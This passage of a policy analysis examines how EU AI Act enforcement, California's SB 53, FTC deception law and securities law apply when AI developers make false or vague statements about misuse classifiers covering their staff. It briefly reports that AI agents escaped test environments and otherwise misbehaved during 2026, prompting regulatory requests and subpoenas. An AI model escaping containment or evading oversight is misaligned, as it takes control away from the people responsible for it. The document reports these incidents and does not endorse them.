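Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI, which she calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. It is not established whether Z.ai signed.

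Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. It must show that it complies by other means and explain why those means are adequate, and the European Commission then assesses the explanation. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. An open licence would not exempt Z.ai from the systemic-risk duties if its model posed systemic risk.

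A developer that has not signed the Code has not promised to write a Model Report in the Code's form. The AI Office may therefore have to request details about unfiltered internal versions that a signatory should have provided without being asked.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, appears to be one of these models.

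The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year.

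The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, linked the requests to the summer's escapes from test environments. It also reported that the Commission was building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

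By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48 said they came from more than 30 companies and concerned safety and security, but Mondaq gives that number only for the copyright requests. The requests do not establish that any company broke the law. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a breach or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. It sent more requests on 2 December, about apps that create fake nude images, but The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it sent these under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

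None of the published descriptions of these requests mentions misuse classifiers for staff. The security questions include "human" risks, which might cover insiders, but the monitoring questions concern models that are publicly available.

The AI Office may have another way to investigate internal tools. It oversees AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, and Mondaq reports that it can inspect premises and interview people about them. If an internal chat tool counts as a system in service in the EU, inspectors might be able to ask the company's engineers which filters are running. They would need to suspect a breach of the rules for AI systems, and those rules do not generally require misuse classifiers.

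### The 100 researchers in Europe

If the hypothetical developer with 100 researchers who have unfiltered access has signed the Code and trains models with systemic risk, the researchers' legal position depends on which model they use.

| Model the researchers use | Does the AI Act apply? | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An unfiltered version of a model on sale in the EU | Very probably | Judge the risk of this use acceptable, and report the version if its safeguards differ |
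| An unreleased model from its own pre-training run, inside a coding agent that EU staff use | Disputed; yes on Pistillo's reading, unless the work is purely scientific | The same, if the Act applies |
| An unreleased model that only staff outside the EU use | Doubtful, unless its output is used in the EU | Possibly nothing |
| A small model built only for laboratory experiments | Probably not | Probably nothing |

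When the model is on sale in the EU, the developer could comply without adding classifiers. It might conclude that vetting, logs and limited access keep the risk from the 100 researchers acceptable, and explain this to the AI Office. The Office could disagree and order stronger protection. The developer would find it harder to defend a risk assessment that left the researchers out.

One of the researchers, or a contractor working with them, could report the gap anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Help Net Security notes that the separate complaints tool, which requires people to identify themselves, does not accept complaints about the duties for general-purpose models. The most useful report would identify a false or missing entry in the developer's documents, because not having classifiers is not in itself a breach.

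## Legal liability when a statement about staff controls is false

American law largely allows developers to say nothing about whether their misuse classifiers cover employees. But a developer that makes a false statement about this may violate California's SB 53 or the federal ban on deceptive business practices. A specific promise is easier to prove false than a vague one.

### California's ban on false statements

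SB 53 contains two bans on false statements (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how it manages that risk. The second ban, which applies only to large developers (DLA Piper, 2025), covers false statements about a developer's "implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

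The first ban applies only to claims about catastrophic risk, but a claim in a blog post or an interview could break it because the ban is not limited to official documents. A false claim about a spam filter would not qualify. A false claim that "our biological-weapons classifiers run on all staff use" probably would, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk probably covers weapons misuse by employees.

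A developer breaches its framework if it leaves some staff without the classifiers it promised in that framework. If it then announces that it has complied, it may also break the second ban.

The bans cover "misleading" statements, so a statement that is literally true can still break them. The hypothetical developer with 2,000 staff could truthfully say that "nearly all staff are covered", although its classifiers check only 10% of the dangerous queries. California's attorney general could argue that this misleads readers about how the company manages the risk from weapons. The company could reply that most of the unchecked queries were planned tests. The section does not define "materially", so a court might have to decide whether the omission was important enough.

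Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith by the developer and "reasonable under the circumstances". The California State Assembly's analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published after SB 53 took effect, shows how the exception might work. In the report, Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms on which the biological-weapons filters were off. If the omission made the report materially misleading, Anthropic could argue it had not known about the gap. The attorney general could still ask whether the company had made reasonable checks before publishing. Once a company learns of such a gap, it can no longer repeat its earlier account in good faith.

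Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a customer or competitor who finds that a statement is false can report it but cannot claim the money.

### What Uber said about its employees

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A false statement counts as deceptive if it is material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. The FTC applied this rule to a statement about staff controls in its case against the ride-hailing company Uber. That case concerned privacy, so it is only an analogy for AI safeguards.

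According to the FTC's analysis of its settlement with Uber, the company had said it "closely monitored and audited internal access to consumers' personal information". Uber built a system for monitoring employees in December 2014, but the FTC alleged that the company stopped using it within a year (Fortune, 2017).

According to the FTC's analysis, from about August 2015 to May 2016 Uber allegedly did not promptly follow up on automated alerts about possible misuse of personal data. For roughly the first six months, it allegedly monitored access only to the accounts of certain high-profile insiders, such as its own executives, and otherwise looked into an employee's access only if a colleague reported it.

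The FTC alleged that Uber's statement was false or misleading given the company's "subsequent failure" to monitor access, so the case did not depend on proving that Uber had no monitoring when it made the statement.

In August 2017, Uber first agreed to settle with the FTC by setting up a privacy programme and undergoing regular independent audits (FTC, 2017). The FTC expanded the settlement in 2018, after alleging that Uber had learned of another intrusion into its customers' data in November 2016, while the agency was still investigating a similar breach from 2014.

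The final order bars Uber from misrepresenting how it monitors internal access to personal data, according to the FTC. It also requires an independent assessment of the privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Uber neither admitted nor denied the allegations, except for some facts it admitted for the purposes of the case. The settlement included no fine for the original statement, but CIO Dive reported in 2018 that each breach of an FTC order could cost a company up to $41,484.

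### How far the comparison carries

The closest parallel to the FTC's case against Uber would be an AI developer that announces classifiers for its staff and later lets them lapse. Uber's customers could not see whether anyone was monitoring its employees, just as a developer's customers cannot see its internal filters. The FTC can demand either company's records.

The phrase "closely monitored" is vague, but that did not protect Uber, because its alleged practice fell so far short of it. A developer that wrote "our safeguards apply to employees" might be similarly exposed if its employees worked under no safeguards at all. The statement would be much harder to challenge if the company had access controls but no classifiers, because access controls are also safeguards.

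The comparison with Uber is weaker on whether the statement matters to consumers. Uber's customers had a direct interest in who could look up their personal data. An employee who asks an unfiltered AI model about pathogens endangers the public but does not change the product customers pay for. The FTC would have to show that people or businesses choose a developer partly because of how it controls its staff. That is plausible for a claim in an advertisement but less so for a sentence in a technical framework that few customers read. SB 53 avoids this difficulty because its bans do not depend on what customers care about.

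Section 5 of the FTC Act has no good-faith exception like California's, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its classifiers were running would have a weaker defence against the FTC than against California's attorney general.

An order like Uber's would suit an AI developer well because it would require ten outside assessments over 20 years, and coverage statements currently get no such regular check. But enforcement can be slow compared with model releases. Uber reached its first settlement about 15 months after the period the FTC complained about, while Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 within three months. Uber also settled, so no court ruled on whether its statement was deceptive.

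### Why vague wording is safer

The table compares what an enforcer would need to prove about different kinds of statement. In each case, the enforcer would also have to show that the error was material.

| Statement | Evidence that it is false or misleading |
|---|---|
| "All employees use the model behind our classifiers" (invented) | Records of one employee using the model without a classifier |
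| "Classifiers cover all staff except 40 testers" (invented) | Records of a 41st person without classifiers |
| Anthropic's former definition of internal users as "our employees" | Proof that the definition implied particular safeguards and that staff lacked them |
| "We aim to hold internal use to a high standard" (invented) | Proof that the company did not have this aim |
| No statement | None, unless a law required the company to disclose the practice |

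OpenAI's August 2026 statement, "We apply these safeguards across research and deployment", sounds broad, but OpenAI did not list misuse classifiers among the safeguards. Its later admission that research workloads often lack its production safeguards therefore does not directly contradict the statement. Someone who read the statement as a promise about classifiers would struggle to prove it false.

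A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, who admits to not knowing what works in court, argues that the law's ban on false statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The argument is sound for voluntary statements about staff, because a company that makes none gives the attorney general nothing to disprove.

The argument overstates the danger to an honest company, because the good-faith exception protects reasonable mistakes. A company can also reduce its risk by being more precise. If 40 testers work without classifiers, saying so is safer than claiming that everyone is covered. The company must then update the number whenever it adds a tool or hires a tester. It could instead give the number for a particular date, but readers would not know whether that number was still correct a month later.

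SB 53 also makes it a little harder to withdraw a promise quietly. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic removed its 2023 promise of misuse detection for internal use before this rule existed. A large developer could still drop such a promise today, but it would have to justify the change if it was material. The rule does not cover promises made only in a blog post, which gives a cautious company another reason to keep promises out of its framework.

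### Employees who know that a statement is false

Employees are much more likely than outsiders to know whether a classifier is running on an internal tool. According to the post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law's whistleblower provisions let employees take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

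The second ground makes a specific statement about coverage more useful to a whistleblower than a vague one. Suppose a company publicly claims that its classifiers cover all staff, but an employee who manages them knows that they do not cover the research tools. If the claim is materially false, it is a violation, and the employee does not have to show that the missing classifiers created a specific and substantial danger. If the company has said only that it "aims" to protect internal use, the employee would probably have to show such a danger, which is hard to do when only one classifier is missing.

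Legislators removed contractors from these protections, although contractors may be the first to notice a gap, as Anthropic's feedback platforms suggest. The summary also does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. An engineer who wanted to tell an embedded evaluator about a missing classifier would therefore be legally safer telling the attorney general instead.

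### Statements to investors

When a developer sells shares to the public, American securities law also lets investors sue over materially false or misleading statements in the registration document for the sale. Anthropic filed such a document, called an S-1, on 26 October 2026.

Anthropic told investors that it had strict guardrails designed to block misuse of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also warned that its classifiers and monitoring systems could be bypassed, outdated or accidentally disabled, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. That last warning matches what had happened on the contractor platforms.

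A warning that something may happen can mislead investors who do not know it has already happened. Anthropic had made the gap public in August, which would weaken any claim that the warning misled investors.

The warnings about insiders in Anthropic's IPO filing mostly concern information leaving the company, not employees misusing a model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions people who might get a job at Anthropic under a false identity to access its data, and employees who might be pressured to share it.

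Securities law may encourage broad warnings more than precise disclosure about staff. An investor who has read that classifiers may be inadvertently disabled will find it hard to claim they were misled when that happens. The warning protects the company even though it doesn't identify which employees work without classifiers.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts, so the inquiry involves the same area of law as the Uber case. The FTC had not yet said whether it had found any violations,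 according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It could use these to compare what a company said with what it did.

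"Safeguarding practices" could include classifiers on employees' queries, but the published descriptions of the subpoenas do not mention staff. This year's safety incidents mostly involved misbehaving agents, so the inquiry may never cover what employees can ask a model.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that, according to a spokesperson, unnamed people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

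States can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The case concerns a public product, but it shows that state officials are willing to treat a developer's safety statements as claims to consumers.

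By early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have announced any findings, complaint or settlement in its inquiry. Asked at a Senate hearing about Google's AI features in schools, the agency's head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, said he could not discuss non-public investigations, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. The same confidentiality could explain the lack of news about Anthropic and OpenAI.
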